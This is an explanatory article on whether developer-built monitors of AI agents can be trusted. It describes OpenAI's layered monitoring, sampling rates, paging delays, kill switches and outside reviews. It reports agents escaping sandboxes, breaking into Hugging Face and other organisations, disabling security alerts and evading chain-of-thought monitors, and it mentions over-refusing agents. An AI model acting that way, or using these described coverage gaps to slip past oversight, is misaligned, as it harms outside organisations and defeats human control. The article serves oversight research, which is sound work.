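# Whether monitors of AI agents can be trusted when the agents' developers build them

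## Agent monitors and the parties they answer to

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a payment service. An agent monitor is a second system, usually another AI model, that reviews the agent's actions and flags or blocks some of them. The company that develops an agent often builds the monitor too, so a customer who worries about the agent has to trust the same company to check it.

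Researchers define "agent" differently. Under the international standard ISO/IEC 22989, an agent is any automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and acts to achieve goals. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, start from that definition and treat being an agent as a matter of degree. They rank a purchasing system that reads invoices, matches them and raises exceptions without anyone approving each step higher than a program that scores an application for a human to decide, which is low on their scale.

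Monitors differ in when they review an agent's actions. The Indian Express describes a design from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, in which one AI system checks each action before it runs and sends doubtful ones to a person. The monitor in OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for business customers, runs alongside the agent, so a harmful action may finish before the alert comes. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the system OpenAI used on its internal coding agents in March 2026 read each session only after it had ended.

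### Why people do not read it all

A person could approve each step instead. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, long worked this way by default, and users approved 97% of the requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests were probably harmless. To test how often people catch dangerous ones, Anthropic had a research vendor run a coding study with 1,053 paid testers and replace one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while Anthropic's monitor blocked 89% of them. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

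Anthropic published those figures while announcing that the monitor would become the default, and the testers had no code of their own at stake, so the gap may be smaller in real work. Still, the decline over a session is hard to attribute to the test setting. People do seem able to review agents when they are shown a whole plan, since users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. They seem to read plans but stop reading small requests after dozens of them. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found a consistent pattern among programmers who work with coding agents. They did little watching in real time and put their effort into setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent and reviewing the result.

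The volume of agents' work also makes them hard for people to monitor. Anthropic found in a study of its own usage data that the longest uninterrupted runs of Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 within three months. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes agents that work at superhuman speed and hand parts of a task to other agents, which leaves a human overseer little chance to step in. OpenAI is using AI to search 50 petabytes of records for what its agents did in a series of recent incidents, at a reported cost of more than $500,000 a day.

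A monitor reduces how much of an agent's record people have to read, but they still have to read some of it. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, list the costs: storing a log of every step, running a second model over it, and paying people with enough expertise to judge the alerts. Developers can greatly reduce the second cost. Anthropic cut the computing overhead of one set of filters from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a thorough one only on what the light check flagged. But each such saving leaves a smaller part of the record for people to see, and whoever designs the monitor chooses which part.

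### Three uses

Developers monitor agents inside their own companies. OpenAI now monitors all of its most advanced reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and reward), its evaluations, and its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Alerts go to OpenAI's own responders. The company described the expanded system on 29 October 2026, after agents in research environments had bypassed security restrictions and accessed systems without authorisation, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*.

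A developer may also include a monitor in a product to check the agent on the customer's behalf. In Claude Code's "auto mode", for example, a monitor takes over the approvals that the user used to give. OpenAI's equivalent for its Astra models looks for signs that the agent has misread its instructions when handling sensitive data or making destructive changes.

In the remaining use, the developer monitors its customers. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes automated safeguards that check customers' requests to its models for suspicious hacking activity. If the activity passes a threshold, OpenAI may suspend access, and the suspension may apply to the whole organisation if the customer has not given each end user a separate identifier. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes similar steps for dangerous biology and chemistry, from a warning email to loss of access, usually after seven days.

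The last two uses are easy to confuse because a business that builds on OpenAI's models can receive both as error messages, with different codes. One code means that the agent may have failed the user, and OpenAI's guide says that such a flag does not establish any wrongdoing by the user. The other means that the user may be a danger to somebody else. Because a misuse monitor is there to protect other people, it can work perfectly and still leave its user worse off, and the user has no grounds to complain that it failed them.

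### Four roles

Whom a monitor answers to depends on who builds it, who sets its rules, who receives its alerts, and who is harmed if it fails. One company can fill several of these roles, but it is rarely the only party harmed by a failure. When OpenAI monitors agents in its own laboratory, it builds the monitor, writes the rules and reads the alerts. Yet it has had to inform more than 100 outside organisations of possible unauthorised activity by its agents, and none of those organisations had a say in the monitoring.

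A hypothetical eight-person firm sells booking software to dental clinics. Its programmers use Claude Code in auto mode, so Anthropic supplies both the agent and the monitor.

Anthropic built the monitor for Claude Code's auto mode. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, at the time of writing, the monitor ran on Sonnet 4.6, one of the company's own models.

Anthropic and the firm both set the monitor's rules, but not equally. Anthropic writes a fixed template for all customers, which tells the monitor how to work out what an action really does and what counts as permission from the user. The firm can specify which places to trust, what to block, and which exceptions to allow. All three settings come with defaults, including more than twenty blocking rules. The firm's administrator can also switch the monitor off. A bank with a security department might rewrite the defaults carefully,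 but an eight-person company busy shipping a product will probably keep them, in which case Anthropic has in effect set all the rules.

When the monitor blocks an action, it notifies the agent and tells it to look for a safer way. No one at the firm has to be told until there have been three blocks in a row or twenty in one session, though the agent may choose to ask someone sooner. OpenAI, by contrast, lets customers have alerts sent to their own servers, but according to its *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, only the owner of a company workspace can arrange this for staff who use ChatGPT or Codex there. Some alerts come without a reason, for instance when the customer has asked OpenAI to retain no data.

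Suppose a programmer asks the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning unused copies of the code on her own machine, and the agent deletes the shared copies on the server. (Anthropic lists a similar case among the incidents that led it to build the monitor.) If the monitor lets the command through, the firm loses work. If the monitor lets the agent leak a patient list, the loss falls on clinics and patients who have never heard of the monitor. Anthropic may lose a customer and some reputation, which is a real stake but different in kind and size.

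### Loyalty and competence

In law and economics, a principal is a party on whose behalf someone else acts. Principals cannot see everything done in their name, an old problem that *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) applies to AI. The standard remedy is monitoring, but when someone else built the monitor, the principal cannot see everything the monitor does either. Principal alignment is the degree to which a monitor serves the party that relies on it rather than another party, such as its builder. "Loyalty" is a short word for this and does not imply that the software has an attitude.

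Legal scholars distinguish between an AI agent's helpfulness and its loyalty. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) describes a hypothetical shopping agent whose maker has a deal with one of the more expensive sellers. The agent buys from that seller but stays under the user's maximum price. It has helped the user but breached the duty of loyalty, which requires an agent to work for the principal and avoid conflicts of interest. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) attributes the breach to the company's secret instructions, which make the agent work partly for the company. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) predicts that the profit motive will push large platforms towards such agents. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) finds only limited evidence that AI agents pursue their own interests, but notes that they still fail their users, for example when a user's confidential information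 is used for marketing or to train new models.

How well a monitor works is likewise separate from whose interests it serves. A monitor might catch nearly every payment its rules treat as suspicious, yet serve the developer because those rules exempt payments to the developer's business partners. Another might serve the dental-software firm, which wrote every rule and receives every alert, but be of little use because it runs on a model so weak that it misses half of the harmful actions.

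A monitor that blocked everything would not be loyal either. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) had 13 models each represent one person, the principal, in a conversation with another who wanted something from them. Nine models failed their principal in fewer than a fifth of the trials. Three failed in more than half, almost always by refusing requests the principal was entitled to make. Li works for a company that sells agents for such conversations. The test covered agents rather than monitors, but a monitor that stops legitimate work fails its principal in the same way.

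A monitor's competence, unlike its loyalty, has standard measures. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 25 of them harmful, and the monitor reviews 800, for a coverage of 80%. Those 800 include 20 of the harmful actions. The monitor flags 16 and misses 4, for a miss rate of 20%. It also flags 39 of the 780 harmless actions it reviews, for a false alarm rate of 5%. So 39 of its 55 alerts are false, despite the low false alarm rate. In total, 9 of the 25 harmful actions get through, the 4 that the monitor missed and the 5 that it never reviewed. That is 36%, well above the miss rate.

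Anthropic's first published figures for auto mode were a miss rate of 17% and a false alarm rate of 0.4%. The miss rate is based on only 52 real cases, so allowing for chance, the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. Tests on other sets of harmful actions found miss rates of 11% for the commands in the study with paid testers and 7% for artificial attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety company. The monitor also does not check when Claude Code reads files or edits them inside the project folder. OpenAI's monitor does not cover requests that reach its models through Chat Completions, one of its older interfaces.

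These rates also depend on how the developer balances misses against false alarms and on what the tester counts as harmful. Anthropic's monitor works in two stages. The fast first stage on its own missed only 6.6% of the 52 cases but blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Anthropic added the slower second stage to remove most of those false alarms and accepted more misses in exchange. Many customers would make the same choice, but a firm with irreplaceable data might not, and none of the three slots directly changes that balance. Anthropic drew the 52 cases from sessions in which one of its employees had refused the action or a later review had flagged it. A miss rate measures how often the monitor fails to find what its tester counted as harmful. If the tester left out something the customer cares about, the customer can't learn anything about loyalty from the rate, even if it is excellent.

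### Who might build the monitor

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading an audit's independence on three scales: who controls the auditor, which technical components the auditor shares with the system under audit, and who could have altered the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three. They intend the scheme for audits, including those by AI systems, but its questions also suit monitors well.

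| Arrangement | Who controls the monitor | What it shares with the agent | Who could alter the records it reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own model | The developer | The model and its training, often the hosting | The developer |
| Another model from the same developer | The developer | Much of the training data and method, often the hosting | The developer |
| A model from a rival developer | The rival | Little by design | The developer or the user, depending on where the monitor sits |
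| An independent company using a developer's model | That company, within the limits its model supplier sets | A great deal, if the supplier also built the agent | The developer or the user |
| A non-profit or state body | That body | Depends on the model it uses | Usually the developer, which grants access |

A product's row can depend on which model its agent runs on. Claude Code's monitor ran on Sonnet 4.6, so the product belonged in the top row when the agent also ran on Sonnet 4.6, and in the row below when the user had picked a different Claude model. The independent companies sell what the research firm Gartner calls guardian agents. According to an article in The Hacker News by a security vendor with an interest in that market, Gartner expects large organisations to need a layer of guardian agents that is independent of any single AI platform, and reports that most of those in use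 are prototypes or pilots.

A developer that owns both an agent and its monitor controls the monitor's settings, including the balance between misses and false alarms, and can change them without asking the people who depend on them. The developer also has a stake in each alert, which may spare it a scandal, delay a release or make its agent look unsafe. A monitor and an agent with the same training may have the same blind spots, so that the monitor misses the very mistakes the agent tends to make. If the developer's instructions conflict with the user's, the monitor may follow the developer's. Ownership also gives the developer's monitor more access to the agent, which could be an advantage. OpenAI's internal system examines both the model's chain of thought (the text in which it reasons before it acts) and patterns of activity inside the model. A company that can reach the model only through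 its public interface cannot examine those patterns.

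## How developers monitor their own agents

According to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), AI monitors are now the main check on agents that work inside the companies that build them, and developers often make those monitors from their own internal models. The most detailed public account of such a system is OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published on 29 October 2026. OpenAI defines misalignment as behaviour that departs from what it expects of a model, such as deceiving people, acting without permission or manipulating a test.

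The system has four automated layers, followed by a human response. The first layer needs so little computing power that it can run on a lot of activity, and each later layer uses more computing power on fewer cases.

In a hypothetical case, OpenAI is testing an agent on a programming task in an environment that is supposed to have no internet connection. The agent finds a password left in a file and uses it to log in to a server unrelated to the task.

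### What OpenAI monitors

The monitors can catch the login only if OpenAI monitors that kind of work. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), an article on a Spanish-language technology news site, the company monitors all training runs and evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, as well as every environment in which those models use tools. The rule for less advanced models is looser. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that OpenAI monitors models it assesses as more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking "across most workloads".

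OpenAI sets these thresholds and also judges which models exceed them. Outsiders cannot check its judgment of a new model or what is left out of "most". In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during cybersecurity evaluations for which OpenAI had not switched these monitors on.

The agent in the example runs on a model of Astra's class, so the system covers it.

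### From the probes to the logs

A model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, as it turns the text it reads into the text it writes. An activation probe is a small classifier that scores how closely those numbers resemble a pattern associated with worrying behaviour. If the score passes a threshold, the activity moves on to the next layer of monitoring.

OpenAI set its probes to catch as many cases as possible and accepts the resulting false alarms, according to NDTV Profit. OpenAI also passes on a random 5% of the activity the probes did not flag, because it is still finding out whether they detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment.

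If the probes miss the Friday login, this sample still gives the next layer a one-in-twenty chance of seeing it. The sample is probably more useful for measuring the probes. Suppose the probes let 10,000 transcripts through, OpenAI sends 500 of those on, and the next layer finds three with real misconduct. Then the probes missed about 60 in all. Customers and regulators would learn a good deal from such a number, but Diario TI reports that OpenAI published no detection rates with its description of the system.

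OpenAI skips the probes and goes straight to the second layer when it monitors its most advanced training runs and its staff's use of Codex. The second layer is a model that reads the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use. It works from the same context that the agent had when it acted.

OpenAI picks the model that does this reviewing and writes its instructions, and both seem to matter. In the company's own tests, monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than those built on its sister models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI concedes that part of the gap came from tuning the instructions for Sol.

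OpenAI also decides how often the reviewer checks the agent's record. For advanced training runs and staff use of Codex, the reviewer reads the record at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to save space. The company is moving towards a check at least every 30 minutes.

In the example, the reviewer would probably flag the login. That might be a mistake, because some cybersecurity tests ask an agent to break into a server. At the third layer, an investigator, itself an AI agent, checks whether it was. It can look up the evaluation's purpose, read the agent's whole history and run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence. OpenAI runs two versions. A security investigator looks for incidents that may require someone to step in, such as an agent leaving its sealed environment, while an alignment investigator looks for behaviour that researchers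 ought to study.

For evaluations, training runs and staff use of Codex, a fourth layer compares the transcript with network logs, other system records and information from earlier incidents. A transcript contains only what the agent wrote and what its tools returned, but the network log should show any connection to the server even if the agent wrote nothing about it. The security investigator then determines whether to alert a person. For other kinds of work, it can send an alert directly from the third layer.

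Any layer can also drop a case. If the investigator wrongly concludes that the test allowed the login, no person sees the flag. OpenAI sets the standard for dismissing a case, and only OpenAI can count the real incidents that its system dismissed.

### When a person gets the alert

When OpenAI has paging switched on, urgent security alerts typically reach its security and training teams within 15 minutes. But so many alerts are false that OpenAI pages people at night only for its most advanced training runs, according to Diario TI. For other work it pages them only during working hours, and for staff use of Codex it does not page them at all. Because the Friday-night agent is taking part in an evaluation, an alert about it could wait until Monday.

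Some critical alerts pause the agent's work automatically. OpenAI is also developing a safeguard that would pause the work whenever nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. Until that safeguard works, false alarms both waste responders' time and limit the hours in which a real alert can reach anyone.

OpenAI also tracks its monitors' flags over the course of a training run and uses them in deciding whether to continue, change or pause the run, according to its *How we measure alignment*. The company concedes there that its monitors may miss misbehaviour.

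When a sample is flagged, OpenAI leaves its reward unchanged and keeps it in training. If a flag lowered the reward, the model could learn to keep misconduct out of its chain of thought while continuing to misbehave, which OpenAI has seen agents do. But leaving the reward unchanged seems to mean that a model that cheats successfully is still rewarded for cheating.

The people who judge the results are also part of the organisation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company's Safety Advisory Group may review decisions on whether the protections are sufficient, and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

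OpenAI likewise chooses which cases the public hears about. In September 2026 it set out its voluntary rules for this in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour. In one case OpenAI has disclosed, an agent switched off security alerts because it thought they were covered by a user's instruction not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. Such reports let other researchers examine the evidence, but readers cannot tell how many cases OpenAI considered and left out.

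### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, which uses data up to 15 July, describes an automated system that reviews transcripts of internal use afterwards, according to a comparison of the three companies by Diario TI (2026). The monitors are weaker models than the ones they watch. A separate monitor searches training data for reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating. Anthropic says it does not train its models against that monitor.

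A late review cannot stop an agent from using a password it finds, but it may still reveal the login in time for someone to change the password. The delay can be long. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* reports that people at Anthropic review roughly 30 summaries a week, and that a risk score may arrive after a colleague has accepted the agent's code.

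Weaker monitors cost less to run, and developers may have less reason to fear that a weak model could deceive them. But a weak monitor may fail to follow what a stronger agent is doing. OpenAI's comparison of its own monitors shows at least that the choice of model can change how much a monitor catches.

Anthropic reviews only a 0.2% sample of part of its traffic, and that part includes the work of the agents behind its cybersecurity incidents. A single harmful transcript there has a 1 in 500 chance of being reviewed. If the same misconduct occurs in *n* transcripts, the chance that at least one is reviewed is 1 − 0.998ⁿ, which is about 18% for 100 transcripts and passes 50% at around 350. With a 5% sample, like the one OpenAI takes of activity its probes did not flag, the chance passes 50% at 14 transcripts. Anthropic can therefore use its sample to learn what its agents commonly do, but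 will hardly ever catch something they do once.

Anthropic says that most high-risk internal use takes place where its monitors operate, but it gives no percentages, so it is unclear how much traffic falls into the sampled part.

Google DeepMind has disclosed less about the monitoring it already uses. Its June 2026 roadmap treats agents as possible insider threats, like employees who might turn against the company, and proposes measuring monitoring by coverage, detection ability and response time. A prototype reviewed about a million coding tasks after they had run and became the basis for a live monitor of Gemini Spark, one of the company's agents. DeepMind reports that most flagged events came from misunderstandings or overeagerness and showed no hostile intent. A DeepMind vice-president told Fortune that part of the plan was already in production, but the company has not said which part.

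### What only the developer can do

The activations, which outside companies cannot reach, seem to be useful for monitoring. Goodfire, which sells tools for examining the inside of models, found a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and built probes to detect it in real time (*Models know when they're reward hacking*, 2026). Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also developed probes that pass doubtful cases to a language model. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026*, those probes look for misuse by customers, such as making weapons or attacking computer systems, and do not address misalignment.

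Developers also hold the raw chain of thought, and when they examine their own agents, they set their own limits on how much they use AI models to do it. METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, used AI models to help read about 1,300 transcripts that included the chain of thought. It had to ask OpenAI repeatedly for a higher limit on its use of those models. The limit rose from 40 million tokens (fragments of words) a minute to 400 million, according to *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026).

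However, raw reasoning may be becoming less useful to monitors. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra reports that the model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi concludes from this that such monitoring has little value where it matters, or soon will, but accepts that monitors can still catch particular attempts when they see both reasoning and actions.

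An agent's reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Diario TI reports that METR found this in an incident with Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, where the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could see the chain of thought and about 50% when it could not. This is one incident, but it suggests that a developer benefits from seeing the chain of thought only if its monitor also judges the actions without it.

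Developers also have the advantage of seeing all the traffic from their agents. A customer who sees an agent use a stray password once may dismiss it as chance. OpenAI's alignment reviewers compare reports across cases, so they could find that the same model has done this in forty other places.

Nobody outside OpenAI can stop an agent in its laboratory, although customers can shut down their own copies of an agent. In November 2026 the company introduced Control Room, a central system for stopping its laboratory agents. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), Control Room gives each research job an identity number. Whenever the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If a monitor or a researcher has ordered a stop, the software starts refusing the job's requests within 35 seconds of the order. If Control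 Room itself fails, the software refuses all requests. The job's own program may keep running, but it gets no more output from the model, so OpenAI does not have to rely on that program to shut itself down. OpenAI also requires every research job involving agents to have an approved safety case, which is a reasoned argument that the work is safe enough.

The 35 seconds begin only when the order arrives. Even with the planned check every 30 minutes, if an urgent alert took another 15 minutes to reach a person, 45 minutes could pass before anyone started to decide what to do. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* adds that OpenAI has given no figures for how often it has used Control Room to stop jobs, or how often a false alert led it to intervene.

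### Duties without a named owner

This control is of little use unless someone has the job of exercising it. Researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk, often found nobody named in the public record as having that job. They applied three safety-analysis methods from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and chemicals to a generic developer, which they constructed from disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The methods are designed to find failures that can arise even when every part of a system works correctly.

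Help Net Security reports that the researchers could find no named person or team responsible for some duties, including pausing or restricting a model, keeping the rules on access up to date, and assessing catastrophic risk. Assessing catastrophic risk is a legal duty under SB 53, a California law on advanced AI. The researchers also found a named role that can approve temporary use of a model before an audit has finished, but none that can withdraw the approval.

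The researchers saw only public descriptions, so someone inside each company may well hold these jobs. But outsiders have no one to ask about who should have acted on an alert.

The analysis also describes how monitoring can weaken without anyone intending it. When a new model replaces an old one, the behavior changes immediately, but the monitor keeps applying rules that suited the old model until somebody updates them. Staff remove rules that have never flagged anything and grant repeated exceptions. Each decision saves work and looks sensible at the time.

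Human reviewers may not make up for this, because they tend to accept the explanation the agent gives with its code. Over months, reviewers also come to judge what is normal by the agent's code and tests, so the agent's blind spots can become part of the tests that should catch them. One of the three methods assumes that people are doing their best under pressure, so it would not describe an agent that was actively working against its controls.

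### The chance of catching an action in time

A developer catches a harmful action in time only if five things happen. The work must be eligible for monitoring, and a monitor must actually review the relevant part of the record. The monitor must flag the action. The flag must then survive any further checks and reach a person, which is escalation. Finally, that person must answer before the harm is done. The chance of timely detection is the product of the five:

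P(timely detection) = P(eligible) × P(reviewed) × P(flagged) × P(escalated) × P(answered in time)

With invented values, it works out as follows.

| Step | Invented value | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Reviewed | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Flagged | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Escalated | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Answered in time | 0.90 | 0.55 |

With these values, the developer would catch only about 55% of harmful actions in time, even though no single value looks alarming. A monitor that never missed anything it reviewed would raise the figure only to 69%. An agent that misbehaves repeatedly gives the monitor more chances to catch it, but only if its work is eligible for review. If it isn't, the monitor reviews none of the harmful actions, however many there are.

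Each value in the product is conditional on the steps before it. The last value, for instance, must be the share of escalated harmful actions that someone answers in time, which may be quite different from the share for all alerts. Suppose staff answer 98% of daytime alerts in time but only 40% of nighttime alerts. If 86% of all alerts come in the daytime, when employees are at work and set off most of the false ones, staff answer 90% of alerts in time overall. But agents also work at night. If half of the real incidents happen then, staff answer only 69% of real incidents in time, and the product falls from 0.55 to 0.42.

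An agent may keep running even after someone promptly acknowledges an alert. In September 2026, OpenAI's monitors detected a model that had bypassed its internet restrictions, and a person acknowledged the alert. The run was supposed to stop automatically but did not, and staff shut it down manually about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

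The developer controls every value in the product, and outsiders can see few of them. By its own count, OpenAI monitors about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, examines what Anthropic and OpenAI publish about their review of agents' actions after the event. It explains that both companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks. They construct transcripts containing harmful actions a misaligned agent might take, then check whether the monitors flag them.

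Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how many flags reach a person after later filters, which can discard them. With the invented values above, a company could publish a rate of 80% when only 72% of the transcripts reached a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently. GovAI points out that this means little if employees notice only the obvious cases.

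GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of output they monitor in each kind of deployment, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the time between an attack and its detection. An outsider could use these figures to estimate most of the factors that determine how likely a company is to catch an attack. GovAI also asks companies to make the synthetic attacks resemble real ones, because a monitor could do well on attacks its developer wrote and still miss what an agent actually does.

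## What incidents and outside reviews have shown

Real incidents provide evidence about monitoring that developers do not select, unlike the synthetic attacks they can write themselves. In 2026 agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations, in several cases during work that the companies hardly monitored. Outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety non-profits, also examined parts of the monitoring at both companies.

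### The weeks before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July 2026. OpenAI was measuring the agents' hacking ability in a test environment that should have kept them off the internet. It had disabled some safeguards so that the results would reflect their full ability. Its misalignment monitors were also off, but its staff and ordinary security tools had detected signs of trouble for weeks beforehand. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

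| Date | What OpenAI saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet without permission | In July, the leaders handling a related incident still did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network | On-call staff traced it to a hacking test and advised that the test need not stop |
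| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of a shared internal service | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 17 July | OpenAI learned that Hugging Face had announced a security incident the day before | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems | Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
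| 20 July | Staff found evidence linking the agents to the Hugging Face breach | OpenAI told Hugging Face, and told the public the next day |

Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. The public learned who was behind it ten days after it began, and 24 days after the security alert of 27 June. OpenAI has since conceded that early signs "could have triggered an earlier response", according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*.

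A misalignment monitor would probably have helped, because it could have read the agents' reasoning and their messages to each other, which the security tools were not built to interpret. But its alerts would have gone to the same company, where employees had seen three warnings by 5 July and the tests were running again two days later.

The alert of 19 July concerned the agents' activity against OpenAI's own infrastructure, which OpenAI's technical report describes as separate from the Hugging Face attack. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, OpenAI might have learned of the Hugging Face breach only from Hugging Face, whose investigators had already found the address of an OpenAI server. Companies buy security tools to protect their own systems, and Hugging Face had no such tool inside OpenAI.

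### Who noticed the other incidents

In June, OpenAI's agents were posting on a German wiki. A moderator noticed and restored the site's front page nine times, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI blocked its agents from posting*. No automated system caught the activity, which stopped on 22 June. Four outside researchers later reconstructed what had happened. OpenAI has since acknowledged the episode and calls it misalignment, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*.

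The public record contains only what somebody noticed. In the wiki incident, the moderator could see that the front page kept changing. An agent that copied a file and left no trace on the site would probably have stayed out of the record, unless OpenAI's own monitors had caught it.

The Hugging Face case prompted similar admissions from Anthropic and Meta, according to ITPro. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The tests dated back to April, so the earliest case may have gone undisclosed for about three months. Anthropic reviews only 0.2% of the kind of traffic those agents produced, so its monitor had little chance of detecting the breaches first.

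By September OpenAI had extended its monitors to training runs, and this time the monitor detected the problem first. A model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been closed. The monitor flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today, but stopping it took about two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its most advanced models while it strengthened containment, Diario TI reports.

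The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), dated the escape to 20 September, and OpenAI had published its account by the 25th. That is half the ten days OpenAI took to disclose the Hugging Face incident in July. The comparison slightly overstates the improvement, because in July OpenAI went public two days after the alert that led it to the agents. Most of the July delay came before anyone at OpenAI knew there was anything to disclose, and the monitor shortened that part in September.

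### OpenAI's replay

OpenAI says its current monitors would have caught the Hugging Face agents in time. It first made this claim in August, in the technical report, which said the warning would have come more than a day before the breach. In October it described a fuller test, in which it replayed the recorded activity with its current monitors running. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox (the isolated environment they worked in) and more than 30 hours before the breach.

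The replay is the company's own test, and Diario TI reports that nobody has published an independent validation of it. METR and Redwood investigated the incident itself. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers worked at OpenAI over a total of six days, mostly on what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. They were trying to understand the agents, and they published two months before OpenAI described the replay. OpenAI also hired CrowdStrike, a security company, to help validate its findings for the August report.

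A monitor can fail a replay, so passing one is some evidence that it works. But OpenAI already knew which behaviour to look for. OpenAI says that when it searched its past training runs after the incident, it deliberately improved its monitor's ability to find the types of behaviour that had occurred in the incident. If it prepared the replay monitors the same way, their passing is weaker evidence that they would catch behaviour the company had not already seen.

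A monitor that flagged everything would also have passed the replay, and with an earlier alert. To judge the result, an outsider would need to know how many alerts the same monitors raise in an ordinary week of hacking tests, when agents constantly attack systems because that is their task. One way to find out would be to freeze the monitors' settings, mix the July transcripts with ordinary ones from the same weeks, and have someone outside the company count the alerts.

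According to OpenAI's timeline, agents reached the public internet on 8 July, about three days before the breach. In the replay, the monitors raised an alert only about 30 hours before the breach, so it seems that either they did not flag the earlier step or the replay did not include it.

Monitoring also depends on how soon someone responds to an alert. In August, OpenAI's technical report said that the most severe alerts would page somebody at any hour. By October, alerts about evaluations had to wait for working hours, and the agents that took data from Hugging Face were in an evaluation. The report describes them breaking out of the sandbox on Thursday, 9 July. They first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers on Friday evening, California time, so an alert about the breakout would still have come in time even if it had been held until Friday morning.

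OpenAI also ran recordings of the incident through "auto-review", a monitor it offers to Codex customers that checks risky steps before the agent takes them. In preliminary experiments, auto-review flagged most of the dangerous actions in each recording that OpenAI tested. In one way this reflects worse on OpenAI than the replay does, because auto-review was already part of its products and OpenAI had not used it in the test. The company had chosen less monitoring for agents working on hacking problems than it recommends to customers who want help with code.

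### METR and Redwood at OpenAI

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood each had one researcher inside OpenAI to test its monitoring of internal agents. According to *Outside evaluators found ways OpenAI's agents could slip past its monitor* (Constantin, 2026), the researchers could read internal code, documentation and OpenAI's instructions to the monitoring model, and they interviewed about a dozen employees. They had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI devices that stayed on the premises.

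METR wanted to estimate how much of the agents' activity OpenAI monitored and find out whether agents could in principle disable or get around the monitor. The exercise was also a pilot for giving outsiders deep access to a company's systems, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*.

The review began on the day OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach and assessed the system as it stood on or before that day, so its findings describe the monitoring OpenAI had when the breach happened. They are weaker evidence about the system in October, because OpenAI was already expanding its monitoring while the researchers were there.

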